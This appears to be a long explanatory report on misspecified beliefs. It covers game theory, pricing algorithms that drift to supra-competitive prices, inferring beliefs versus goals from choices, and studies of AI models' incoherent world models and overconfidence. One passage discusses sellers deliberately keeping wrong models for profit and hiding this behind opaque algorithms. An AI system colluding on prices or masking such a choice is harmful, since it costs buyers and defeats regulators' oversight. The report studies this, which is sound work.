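Investing 1 is always better for the individual than investing 2, so realists invest 1. A second group wrongly believes that productivity is b times total investment, minus 6, and learns b from experience. When its members are rare, they nearly always meet realists. They invest 2, see a productivity of 3 and conclude that b is 3. This makes investing 2 look worthwhile even with a partner who invests 1. They earn 0.5, while the realists earn 2.

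When agents with the distorted belief are common, they mostly meet each other. Both invest 2, productivity is 4, and they conclude that b is 2.5. At this value, investing 2 seems worthwhile with a partner who does the same but not with a realist. They therefore earn 2.5 from each other, while any realist who meets them earns 2. An assessor who tested one such agent among realists would misjudge how a population of them would fare.

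These results depend on people knowing which group their opponent belongs to. He and Libgober point out that holders of the correct model would never earn less than the others if players could not recognise an opponent's group, knew one another's strategies and always played the same game.

### Pricing algorithms that ignore their rivals

Sellers who set prices by algorithm often use a wrong model of this general kind, treating sales as depending only on their own price because that is simpler. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) simulated two such sellers. Each seller's average sales were 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price, and neither had any costs. In the Nash equilibrium both charge 0.4, while a single owner of both firms would charge 0.8.

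Each algorithm chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00. It scored each price by its average profit so far plus a bonus if it had rarely been tried, and charged the price with the highest score. Hansen and colleagues ran this for two million rounds, repeated it 500 times, and varied the random noise in the profits that the algorithms observed. The median price in the last thousand rounds was 0.47 with the most noise and 0.75 with the least.

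The algorithms never communicated or took account of each other's prices. But when there was little noise, they reacted to similar results in similar ways and began to change their prices together. Their typical prices ended up within a cent of each other in 69 per cent of the least noisy simulations and 3 per cent of the noisiest.

When both sellers always charge the same price, a seller who raises its price by 0.1 sees its sales fall by only 0.03, because its rival's price rises too. If it alone had raised its price, its sales would have fallen by 0.09. Demand therefore looks to the seller like 0.48 − 0.3 × price, for which the best price is 0.8. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias.

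Hansen and colleagues prove a version of this result for sellers with two prices and no noise. From the third round on, both always charge the same price, and the share of rounds at the low price shrinks to zero. With prices of 0.4 and 0.8 and the demand above, each seller would see recent profits of 0.144 at the low price and 0.192 at the high one. A seller that cut its price alone would earn 0.24, but neither seller does this once their prices always match.

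The pattern depends on the algorithm as well as the noise. When the sellers instead experimented independently and at random in 1 per cent of rounds, the median price stayed between 0.41 and 0.42 at every noise level.

These simulations also show that the measured cost of a wrong model depends on the benchmark. In the least noisy setting, the sellers earned 81 per cent of what they could have earned by choosing the best reply to their rival's prices. But two sellers who both charge 0.75 earn 0.191 each, a third more than they would in the Nash equilibrium.

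Hansen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real markets, using the prices of 830 products on Amazon collected in 2014 and 2015. Where demand seemed steadiest, the prices of the top two sellers moved together more closely and were higher relative to those of other sellers. This evidence is only suggestive, because they inferred how steady demand was from the flow of customer reviews and did not know which algorithms the sellers used.

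### Does the sellers' advantage last?

Later work has focused on sellers who fit a straight demand line to their own past prices and sales, then charge the price that looks best. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) credit Cooper and colleagues with showing in 2015 that such sellers can get stuck below, at or above the Nash price, depending on their early data. Baek and colleagues ask which of these outcomes arises when sellers first charge independent random prices for a period.

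Prices provably end up above the Nash level if the sellers' initial prices are similar enough and are both above or both below that level. In a market with two sellers, this condition holds for at least a quarter of all possible pairs of average starting prices. Suppose each seller's sales are 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price, which gives a Nash price of about 1.56 and a joint monopoly price of about 2.08. If both sellers start with prices around 1, both soon raise them. The shared rise makes demand look less sensitive to price than it is, so they raise prices further. In the limit of very small initial experiments and very long histories, they reach 2.08. If they start around 1.8, they end up at 1.8.

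Baek and colleagues also simulated a rental market using demand estimates for Greater Boston. Prices again rose above the competitive level, fairly quickly and under a broad range of starting conditions. The simulation makes the result more plausible for real markets, but it doesn't show that Boston landlords' software behaves this way.

In these models the sellers stop experimenting after the initial period. According to Baek and colleagues, sellers in two other 2026 papers (Light and Wang; Yang and others) keep making small independent price changes, and prices then fall to the Nash level unless something else links the sellers. Independent changes break the correlation, so each seller can measure how its sales respond to its own price.

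Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, ask whether sellers would choose to ignore their rivals. They compare "oblivious" sellers, who leave rivals' prices out of their demand model, with "informed" sellers, who include them. If all sellers are oblivious and experiment less and less, many long-run prices are possible. They show three simulations with identical settings and the demand used above, in which chance alone led to prices near the Nash level, near the monopoly level and in between.

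Such high prices are fragile. Wu and Zeevi find that an oblivious seller who experiments much more than its rivals learns to price well, while the rivals in general keep losing revenue, so every seller has a reason to experiment more. If they all keep experimenting, prices converge to the Nash level, and the sellers also bear the cost of experimenting. A seller who switches to the informed model avoids this cost and earns more than oblivious rivals. If sellers can choose their model, the only stable outcome is that all are informed and charge Nash prices.

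The two 2026 results are compatible. Baek and colleagues show what happens while all sellers keep the wrong model and stop experimenting, and Wu and Zeevi show why a seller may prefer to drop that model and keep experimenting. High prices should therefore last longest where rivals' prices are hard to observe or experiments are expensive.

### Who gains and who loses?

In the output duopoly, firm 1's fixed belief that the intercept is 15 raises its own profit by 2 and lowers its rival's by 7. The price falls from 4 to 3, so buyers gain 8.5.

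With the pricing algorithms, the sellers gain at their customers' expense. If both sellers in Hansen and colleagues' paper charge 0.75 instead of 0.4, they earn about 0.09 more per round between them. Buyers lose about 0.22, more than twice the sellers' gain, because they pay more and buy less. An assessor who looked only at the sellers' profits would therefore count a harmful error as an improvement.

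Hansen and colleagues suggest that sellers may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified". Wu and Zeevi add that sellers can easily deny such a choice because algorithms are opaque. A regulator who sees only prices can't tell whether two sellers who both charge 0.75 have misunderstood demand or have chosen a wrong model of it because that is more profitable.

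## Can an observer tell a distorted belief from a different goal or a poor decision?

The regulator's difficulty in telling a mistake from a strategy also arises when one agent makes one decision, as in the untested software release. Releasing has a payoff of 10 if the software works and −90 if it fails, testing has a payoff of 0, and the true chance of failure is 0.3.

### Three agents who release

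Agent A believes that the chance of failure is 0.05 and counts the full cost, so it values the release at 5. Agent B knows the true chance but counts only one-ninth of the cost, perhaps because other people bear the rest. It values the release at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Both agents release. If we count the full cost, each release is worth −20. But B's release is worth 4 by its own standards, so B has made no mistake.

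An observer could try to separate them by raising the cost of failure, C. An agent that believes the chance of failure is p and counts a share k of the cost stops releasing when C reaches

10 × (1 − p) / (k × p).

A stops at 190 and B at 210, so the two still look much alike. The observer needs two numbers, p and k, but has measured only one. If he assumes that A knows the true chance of failure, he will conclude that A ignores 88 per cent of the cost. If he assumes that B counts the full cost, he will conclude that B believes the chance of failure is 0.045. Both conclusions would be wrong, because A has a false belief and B has a different goal. Changing the gain from a success doesn't help him tell them apart, because both stopping points move in the same proportion.

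The observer can do better by offering each agent a bet, in the form of a ticket that pays 1 if the release fails. If a payment is worth as much to the agents after a failure as after a success, A will pay up to 0.05 for the ticket and B up to 0.30. The observer can infer p from the highest price each agent will pay, and then infer k from the agent's stopping point.

An observer can also use evidence to tell the agents apart. If both see the records of a hundred comparable releases, thirty of which failed, A will raise its estimate and start testing, while B will learn nothing new and keep releasing. B will change its choice only if it has to bear more of the losses from failures. But the evidence won't change A's choice either if its subjective model allows only failure rates up to 0.05. An agent that doesn't respond to good evidence may therefore have a different goal or a misspecified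 model.

Agent C knows the true chance and counts the full cost, but sometimes chooses badly. If it follows the logit formula with a precision of 0.1, it releases 12 per cent of the time, since releasing is worse than testing by 20. An observer cannot tell C from A or B by a single release, but can do so from a series of similar decisions, because A and B release every time. This works only if C's mistakes are irregular, since a C that made the same mistake every time would look as consistent as A and B.

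### When a bet misleads

Formenti traces the idea behind the ticket to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who held that a person's willingness to act on her beliefs reveals how strongly she holds them. Since her bets also depend on how much she values the prizes, both had to make extra assumptions about utility. Under Savage's axioms, only one set of probabilities and one utility function can represent a person's preferences, apart from the choice of zero and unit for the utility scale.

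This uniqueness depends on an outcome having the same utility whatever the state of the world. Suppose instead that the utility of an outcome x can depend on the state s. The expected utility of an action is then

Σ p(s) × u(x,s) = Σ q(s) × [ p(s)/q(s) ] × u(x,s),

where q is any other set of probabilities that gives every state some chance. Someone with beliefs q and the utilities in the bracketed version would make exactly the same choices as someone with beliefs p and the original utilities. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accordingly derive a version of Savage's theory with event-dependent utility in which the probabilities are not unique.

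Suppose B discounts everything that happens after a failure, including the payment from the ticket, to one-ninth of its normal value. It values the payment at 0.3 × 1/9 ≈ 0.033. B pays the ticket price whether or not the release fails, so each unit of the price costs it 0.7 + 0.033 = 0.733. The most it will pay is 0.033/0.733, or about 0.045, almost the same as A. In any bet on the release, B now behaves exactly like an agent that values all payments normally and believes the chance of failure is 1/22.

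B's bets show no sign that anything is wrong. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* warns that even when a person's preferences look independent of the state, the probabilities derived from a standard theorem may not be her beliefs.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers state-dependent utility the main problem in inferring beliefs from preferences, and argues that a full solution needs more than choices. According to most of the literature, the problem can be solved only when the agent can influence which state occurs. To see why influence helps, suppose the observer offers a repair that everyone agrees will cut the chance of failure by one percentage point. A values success 100 units more than failure, so it will pay up to 1 for the repair. B values success only 20 units more and will pay at most 0.27, even if it also discounts the price after a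 failure. The observer can therefore tell the two agents apart by what they will pay, although their bets were nearly identical. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, rejects the claim that only influence can solve the problem, and argues that some models of belief are less exposed to the problem than others.

The observer could also offer a ticket on someone else's comparable release, whose failure would cause B no loss. But both tests add an assumption about B's beliefs. B has to agree that the repair works as described, or that the two releases are equally risky.

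### Any goal fits any behaviour

So far we have mostly assumed that agents choose well given their beliefs and goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without this assumption. They study inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. They call the agent's complete pattern of behaviour its policy, and represent its goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner turns the reward function into the policy, and includes all the agent's biases and false beliefs.

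An observer who knows the policy looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function, some planner produces the policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. The table shows five explanations for an agent that releases its software every time.

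| What the agent wants | How it chooses | Quality of its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Successful releases, with the full cost of failure counted | Best response to a false belief | Good choices, but a costly mistake about the world |
| Successful releases, with one-ninth of the cost counted | Best response to a correct belief | No mistake |
| Nothing | Releases whatever its goal is | Nothing at stake |
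| To release | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Perfect |
| Not to release | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | As bad as possible |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, the usual way to exclude absurd ones, favours the last three, even though these seem absurd. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must at least reproduce the policy, and the last three add very little to a bare description of it, while an account that people would find reasonable has to add a great deal. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to include how strong this influence is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

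Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't separate the reasonable account from its exact opposite. If someone seeks a goal and plans fairly well, an agent with the opposite goal that plans equally badly would behave the same way. The second description is about as short as the first because it only adds two minus signs.

Watching the agent for longer does not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. An assistant cannot guarantee safety by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and others which implies that, whatever the assistant does, there is some possible goal under which it loses at least half of the most it could have lost.

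The argument has two weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, and one can invent a language in which the reasonable account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable account must be complex, but they support this with examples rather than a proof. Neither weakness affects the proof that any reward function fits the behaviour.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about when others are irrational, so they presumably share such assumptions. We can easily accept that an agent does not systematically choose what is worst for it, which rules out the last row of the table. But A and B remain, and no general idea of rationality favours one over the other. To choose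 between them, the observer needs to know something about the agent's beliefs or how it values failures.

### Inferring mistaken beliefs from actions

Some methods assume that the agent chooses nearly optimally, but for a world that works differently from the real one. This assumption best suits the study of distorted beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses it to estimate what people believe about an environment's dynamics, meaning the rules for how actions change the environment.

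Suppose a woman wants to move a cart to a mark 6 metres away. She thinks each push moves it 1 metre, but it moves 2. She gives it six pushes in a row, and it stops at 12 metres. An observer who assumes that she knows how the cart works will conclude that she was aiming for 12 metres. An observer who knows where she was aiming can infer her mistake about the pushes. If he later sees her give the cart nine pushes and doesn't know her goal, he can infer that she wants it to stop at 9 metres, and an assistant could help her stop it there.

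Reddy and colleagues report that their method models people's intentions more accurately, both in simulations and in a small study with 12 participants. But the method attributes systematic errors to beliefs about the dynamics, so it would misread someone who understood the cart but cared little about hitting the mark.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) estimates an agent's goals and its beliefs about the dynamics at the same time. The method first trains a collection of controllers that each act optimally for a different combination of goals and assumed dynamics. It then finds the combination that best explains the observed behaviour. In a test on a simulated agent with known goals and beliefs, it recovered both. The method can identify the combination here because it only considers optimal controllers of a specified kind, and real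 agents may not be of that kind.

The observer therefore has a subjective model too, and it may be misspecified. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that no model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, except perhaps in narrow domains, and that inaccurate ones might lead to systematically wrong conclusions about what people want. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how far the inferred goal can be from the true one when the model is inaccurate. For agent A the gap is large, because an observer who assumes that A's beliefs are correct concludes that A ignores most of the harm it causes. More observations of A's stopping point would only make him more certain of this. The error matters less if he only wants to imitate A, since he can predict its choices correctly without knowing why A makes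 them.

### The same choices from noise or from optimism

Irregular choices seemed to identify agent C as one that makes mistakes in choosing. But a distorted belief can produce the same irregular choices.

In *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, a player knows roughly what each action is worth and how far its payoff may differ from that estimate. She doesn't know whether the payoffs of different actions tend to rise and fall together, because she sees only the payoff of the action she took. She optimistically believes the payoffs are related in the way that gives the highest average payoff for whichever action turns out best.

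Suppose a student is choosing between two careers. She expects the first to be worth 1 and the second 0, but each is equally likely to turn out 1 better or 1 worse. If both turn out better or both turn out worse, the better career is worth 1 on average. If one turns out better exactly when the other turns out worse, it is worth 1.5. An optimist believes that the two move in opposite directions. Under that belief, the second career beats the first half the time, so the model predicts that she chooses it half the time. If she believed that the two moved together, she would always choose the first.

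The shape of the uncertainty about each action determines how choice probabilities respond to expected payoffs. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* shows that if this uncertainty follows a suitably shifted exponential distribution, the choice probabilities follow the logit formula exactly. When the expected payoffs of two actions differ by 1, the same 88 to 12 split can therefore come from a player who has a precision of 2 and makes independent random errors, or from one who holds an optimistic belief about payoffs she has never been able to compare.

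A player who sees only one payoff at a time cannot correct this optimism, however much she experiments, because she never learns how the payoffs of different actions are correlated. To correct it, someone would have to show her the results of several actions under the same conditions.

An observer can learn something about an agent's errors by changing its options, but not where the errors come from. Suppose a traveller can take a train worth 1 or one of several identical buses worth 0.9. With logit choices at a precision of 1, the probability that she takes the train falls from 52 per cent with one bus to 11 per cent with nine, and approaches zero as the number of buses grows. If she is optimistic and her uncertainty about each option follows a uniform distribution of width 1, the probability falls from 55 to 19 per cent and never goes below 10. An experiment with many buses could therefore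 rule out the logit formula. It would not show that the traveller is optimistic, because a freely chosen distribution of random errors can also reproduce these frequencies, as Haile and colleagues proved.

### Asking people what they believe

A researcher can ask people for their beliefs, rather than infer them from choices, and check whether their choices are best responses to those beliefs. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had subjects play 14 two-person games with three actions per player and state how likely they thought the opponent was to take each action. On average, subjects failed to best respond to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. The mismatch remained when Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker allowed for noisy choices. The stated beliefs also reflected deeper strategic thinking than the actions did, which suggests that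 people saw the games differently when predicting than when choosing.

*Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists seven earlier studies in which 52 to 89 per cent of choices were best responses to stated beliefs. These include experiments by Rey-Biel, by Nyarko and Schotter, and by Manski and Neri. The rates are hard to compare because someone choosing at random would best respond half the time with two actions but only a third of the time with three. The last column of the table corrects for this by assuming that people either best respond or choose at random.

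| Experiment | Number of actions | Best responses to stated beliefs | Expected from random choice | Share of choices that are deliberate best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Rey-Biel, constant-sum games | 3 | 69% | 33% | 54% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 50% | 78% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 57% |

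*Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, an early account of Rey-Biel's experiment, gives several possible reasons for its higher rate. The two players' payoffs always added up to £12, so no action could increase the total, and a subject who cared about fairness could help the opponent only by giving up the same amount. Subjects also reported their beliefs by saying how many of ten opponents would choose each action, which people may find easier than stating a probability.

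That account also discusses several objections to asking people for their beliefs. People may not be able to put numbers on their beliefs, and being asked may change how they play. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking had mostly insignificant effects on play.

Paying for accurate answers can also lead people to misreport their beliefs. Researchers often use a quadratic scoring rule, for example by paying 1 − (r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.79 from reporting 0.7 and 0.75 from reporting 0.5. But the 0.75 is certain, so a risk-averse person may report 0.5 instead. She may also insure herself by stating a belief that pays well when her action pays badly. Rey-Biel limited this incentive by paying at most £2 for beliefs and up to £11 for actions. Wolff and Folli paid for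 accuracy with lottery tickets for a fixed prize, which removes the effect of risk aversion. A scoring rule is still a kind of bet, so reported beliefs can also be misleading if a payment is worth more to the person in one state than in another.

Wolff and Folli's own results suggest a different reason for the mismatch. In their main experiment, 55 participants chose one of four boxes and won €7 if a randomly drawn participant in an earlier experiment had chosen a different one. Before each choice, they saw between 0 and 360 of the choices from that experiment. Wolff and Folli expected more information to make choices more consistent with stated beliefs, but the rate of best responses did not rise with it.

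To explain this, they propose that a person draws a probability from a range of plausible ones each time she needs a belief, rather than holding a single one. She may draw a different probability when she chooses than when a researcher asks for her belief. Suppose she has two options, and nine draws in ten favour the first. Her choice and her stated belief agree only 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An observer would count the other 18 per cent as poor decisions, although each time she chose the better option given the belief she had drawn. More information does not always help, because information that contradicts her original belief makes her less certain.

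In a second experiment, Wolff and Folli asked participants for their beliefs again after seven seconds, without new information, and many gave different answers. Friedman and Ward had also found that repeated answers vary. A low rate of best responses is therefore weak evidence that people choose badly, unless the researcher has measured how stable their beliefs are.

A researcher can also set subjects' beliefs instead of measuring them. The experiment Fong describes did this by having subjects play against rational computers, which also removed any wish to be fair or generous to the other player. The remaining departures from equilibrium play are then probably due to limited reasoning, provided subjects understood and believed what they were told about the computers.

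### Extracting a world model from choices

An observer who sets an agent's goals can use its choices to learn what it believes about the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently capable agent's choices reveal a world model, which they define as an approximation of the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action.

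Their method gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the observer could ask an agent to achieve either at most k failures in ten releases or more than k, and see which it pursues. If the true chance of failure is 0.3, "at most 2" succeeds 38 per cent of the time and "at most 3" succeeds 65 per cent of the time. A good agent will therefore aim for more than 2 failures when k is 2, but at most 3 when k is 3. From this switch, the observer can infer that the chance of failure is between about 0.26 and 0.36. Longer sequences narrow the range.

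The theorem requires the agent to be competent at every goal with up to n steps. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its maximum failure rate. The error in the extracted probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 at 9 steps, 0.10 at 51 steps and 0.02 at 1,001 steps. The bound is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01, the maximum error at 51 steps is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a competent agent could be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

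Richens and colleagues also prove that the method fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can choose optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and does not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and may choose at random.

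The theorem requires a competent agent, which makes it a poor tool for finding distorted beliefs. Suppose agent A is asked to achieve either no failures in ten releases or at least one. It believes the chance of no failures is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, so it tries for none. The true chance is 0.7¹⁰, or 3 per cent, and the other goal would have succeeded 97 per cent of the time. A therefore has a δ of about 0.97. For sequences of ten steps, the maximum error in the formula is then above 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

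Richens and colleagues tested agents that had learned about an environment with 20 states and 5 actions from randomly generated experience, and that failed completely at some goals. These agents also violated the theorem's assumption, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the true probabilities with a low average error. Average competence may therefore be enough in simple environments. But these agents' errors came from limited experience, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for an agent whose subjective model excludes the truth.

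Richens and colleagues suggest adapting the method to distorted beliefs by assuming that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own world model, rather than that the agent is competent in the real world. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same bound on the error. When A tries for no failures in ten releases, the observer learns that A believes the chance of failure is below about 0.07.

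This version assumes that the agent has a world model, pursues the goals it is given and plans well. It requires less than Savage's theorem, which needs consistent preferences over all the options, not just a first choice. But if an agent knows the true probabilities and plans badly, the observer will again mistake a poor decision for a false belief. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their original method can also miss what a poor planner knows, and that examining a neural network's internal activity may reveal it.

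## Are the world models of AI agents distorted, and do the agents act on them?

With AI models, unlike with people, researchers can pose the same problem hundreds of times in separate sessions, so that one answer cannot influence the next. They can also often choose exactly what data a model learns from. Since 2024 they have used this control to test whether models have a coherent picture of their environment and of other players, and whether the models' choices fit that picture.

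### Good predictions from an incoherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that good predictions can be weak evidence that an AI agent has an accurate world model. In one of its examples, two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

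Their main test used taxi trips in Manhattan. They turned trips into lists of directions such as "north, east, east" and trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. They gave the networks no map. They trained one network on the shortest route for each trip, one on routes that were shortest after small random changes to the distances, and one on random walks through the streets.

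All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. But the routes open to a driver from a given corner to a given destination don't depend on how she reached the corner, and the networks' predictions often did. The network trained on shortest routes treated two ways of reaching the same point as equivalent only 10 per cent of the time, and the one trained on random walks did so 50 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each network's directions. Even the random-walk map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional errors can't explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

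Vafa and colleagues tested whether the false maps matter by replacing some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour. The table shows how often the networks still produced a valid route.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
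| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The networks trained on efficient routes resemble the commuter who never takes the back road. Training in effect picks the description with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data, and errors about situations that never occur in the data don't increase that divergence, so the implied map can be badly wrong about them. Random walks cover more situations. The random-walk network was larger than the one trained on shortest routes, but size doesn't explain its advantage, because the network trained on altered distances was just as large and handled detours no better than the shortest-route network. The random-walk network also had about three times as many training sequences as the altered-distance network, so the amount of data may also have helped.

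Unlike the commuter, these networks did not choose the routes they learned from. An agent that learned a city from its own efficient trips would, like the commuter, learn from narrow data that it produced.

Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, puzzles about three people in three seats. When the clues fixed everyone's seat, GPT-4 always answered correctly. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged the same further clues acceptable in both cases only 21 per cent of the time. The other models did so 8 to 53 per cent of the time. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

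### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

A network could have a single, stable world model even if that model is wrong. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a model in a transformer they trained to predict planets' next positions, using 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. In new solar systems, the transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

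Newton's law explains these orbits by a force proportional to the two bodies' masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on examples of this force and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One depended on a single mass and left out distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law for every sample.

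Equilibrium models could more easily handle an agent with one wrong law than a network that behaves as if the law changed from sample to sample. Suppose an agent is certain that gravity weakens in proportion to distance, not to its square. It has a misspecified subjective model, and we could work out which strength of gravity best fits its data and how it would then steer a spacecraft. We have no such single description of the network, so an assessor might need a separate subjective model for each task.

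But the test measures what a network learns from a small amount of new training, so it could miss correct information about masses and distances that the network holds in a form this training does not use. Vafa and colleagues would reply that failure on a new task matters whatever the cause, because people use such networks as tools for new tasks. They also found that networks that scored better on their test of world models adapted better to new tasks in the board game Othello.

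The Othello experiments suggest that a network merges positions that allow the same next moves instead of learning the true state. A network trained to reconstruct the board from a list of moves often produced a board with misplaced pieces but the correct legal moves. A player in an analogy-based expectation equilibrium similarly merges situations into classes. In Othello, the classes come from the task of predicting legal moves, so an assessor could guess them before observing any mistakes.

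### Agents that overestimate their own success

The taxi and planet networks only predict, while an agent built on a language model also acts. One belief it needs is an estimate of how likely its actions are to succeed, which researchers can compare with how often they do succeed.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. People were about as accurate as the more advanced models but much less overconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (December 2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude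 models did improve.

The most recent figures come from *Blind Spots* (October 2026), which covers tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each model read a task's description and estimated its chance of success before starting. On one set of tasks, the average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B (the last two are small models). On a harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

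As with the software agent, such an error lowers the agent's payoff only if it changes the agent's choice. Suppose an agent gains 10 by completing a task and loses 10 by failing, and its true chance of success is 30 per cent. The expected payoff from attempting the task is then −4. An agent that overestimates its chance by 13 percentage points values the attempt at −1.4 and declines it. An agent that overestimates by 38 percentage points expects to gain 3.6, so it attempts the task and loses 4 on average.

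Experience does not reliably correct overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. When shown their earlier failures, some models lowered their estimates of success and made much better decisions, but others did not. A model that does not adjust after seeing its failures may be unable to represent a low success rate, or it may handle the evidence badly, and these results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

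### Beliefs about other players

In games, an agent also needs beliefs about how others reason. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separated these beliefs from the choices agents make based on them. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba, all now more than a year old. In one set of experiments, they told each model how many steps ahead its opponents reasoned, as in Fong's experiment with people, and in another they let the models form their own beliefs about this.

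They used three games:

- **Number guessing.** Eleven players pick numbers from 1,250 to 8,761, and whoever is closest to 90 per cent of the average wins. Level-0 players choose the midpoint, about 5,005, so the next levels choose about 4,505, 4,054 and 3,649.
- **Money requests.** Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Level-0 players ask for 20, level-1 players for 19, and so on down to 11. The best response to 11 is 20, which starts the cycle again.
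- **An unnamed table of payoffs.** Each player has six actions and both receive the same payoff. The game has no story, so a model cannot rely on having read about it. For the player who picks a row, the first six levels of reasoning each lead to a different action, so a choice reveals how many steps the model took.

When given a belief about their opponents, most models could choose the action that matched it, even when choosing it took many steps. Models trained to reason at length before answering did clearly better than the others, but writing more did not by itself make a model more accurate.

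Models did worst at number guessing, which Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli attribute mainly to poor arithmetic. The researchers accepted any number within 5 per cent of the target in this game, but only the exact best response in the other two. Widening the margin to 10 per cent often improved the results considerably. This only weakly supports their explanation, because neighbouring levels of reasoning are also 10 per cent apart. A model that reasoned one step too far and picked about 3,284 instead of 3,649 would be right at the edge of the wider margin.

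Even the wider band excludes some best responses. If the other ten players all choose 4,505, any number from about 3,430 to 4,504 wins outright, because it is closer than 4,505 to 90 per cent of the average. A model that answers 3,500 has therefore chosen a best response, but Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli would count it as wrong. Their accuracy rates for this game understate how often the models chose a best response.

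### How clever do models think people are?

When the researchers did not say how opponents reasoned, the models usually stopped after three or four steps, although many could go much further. The table gives each model's most common depth of reasoning. The first column comes from the game above, played against people, and the others come from the standard two-thirds game, with numbers from 0 to 100. "Equilibrium" means the model went straight to the lowest number.

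| Model | People (90% of average) | People (two thirds) | Language models (two thirds) | Experts (two thirds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 3 | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3 | 2 | 4 | Equilibrium |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Equilibrium |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 9 | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | 4 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
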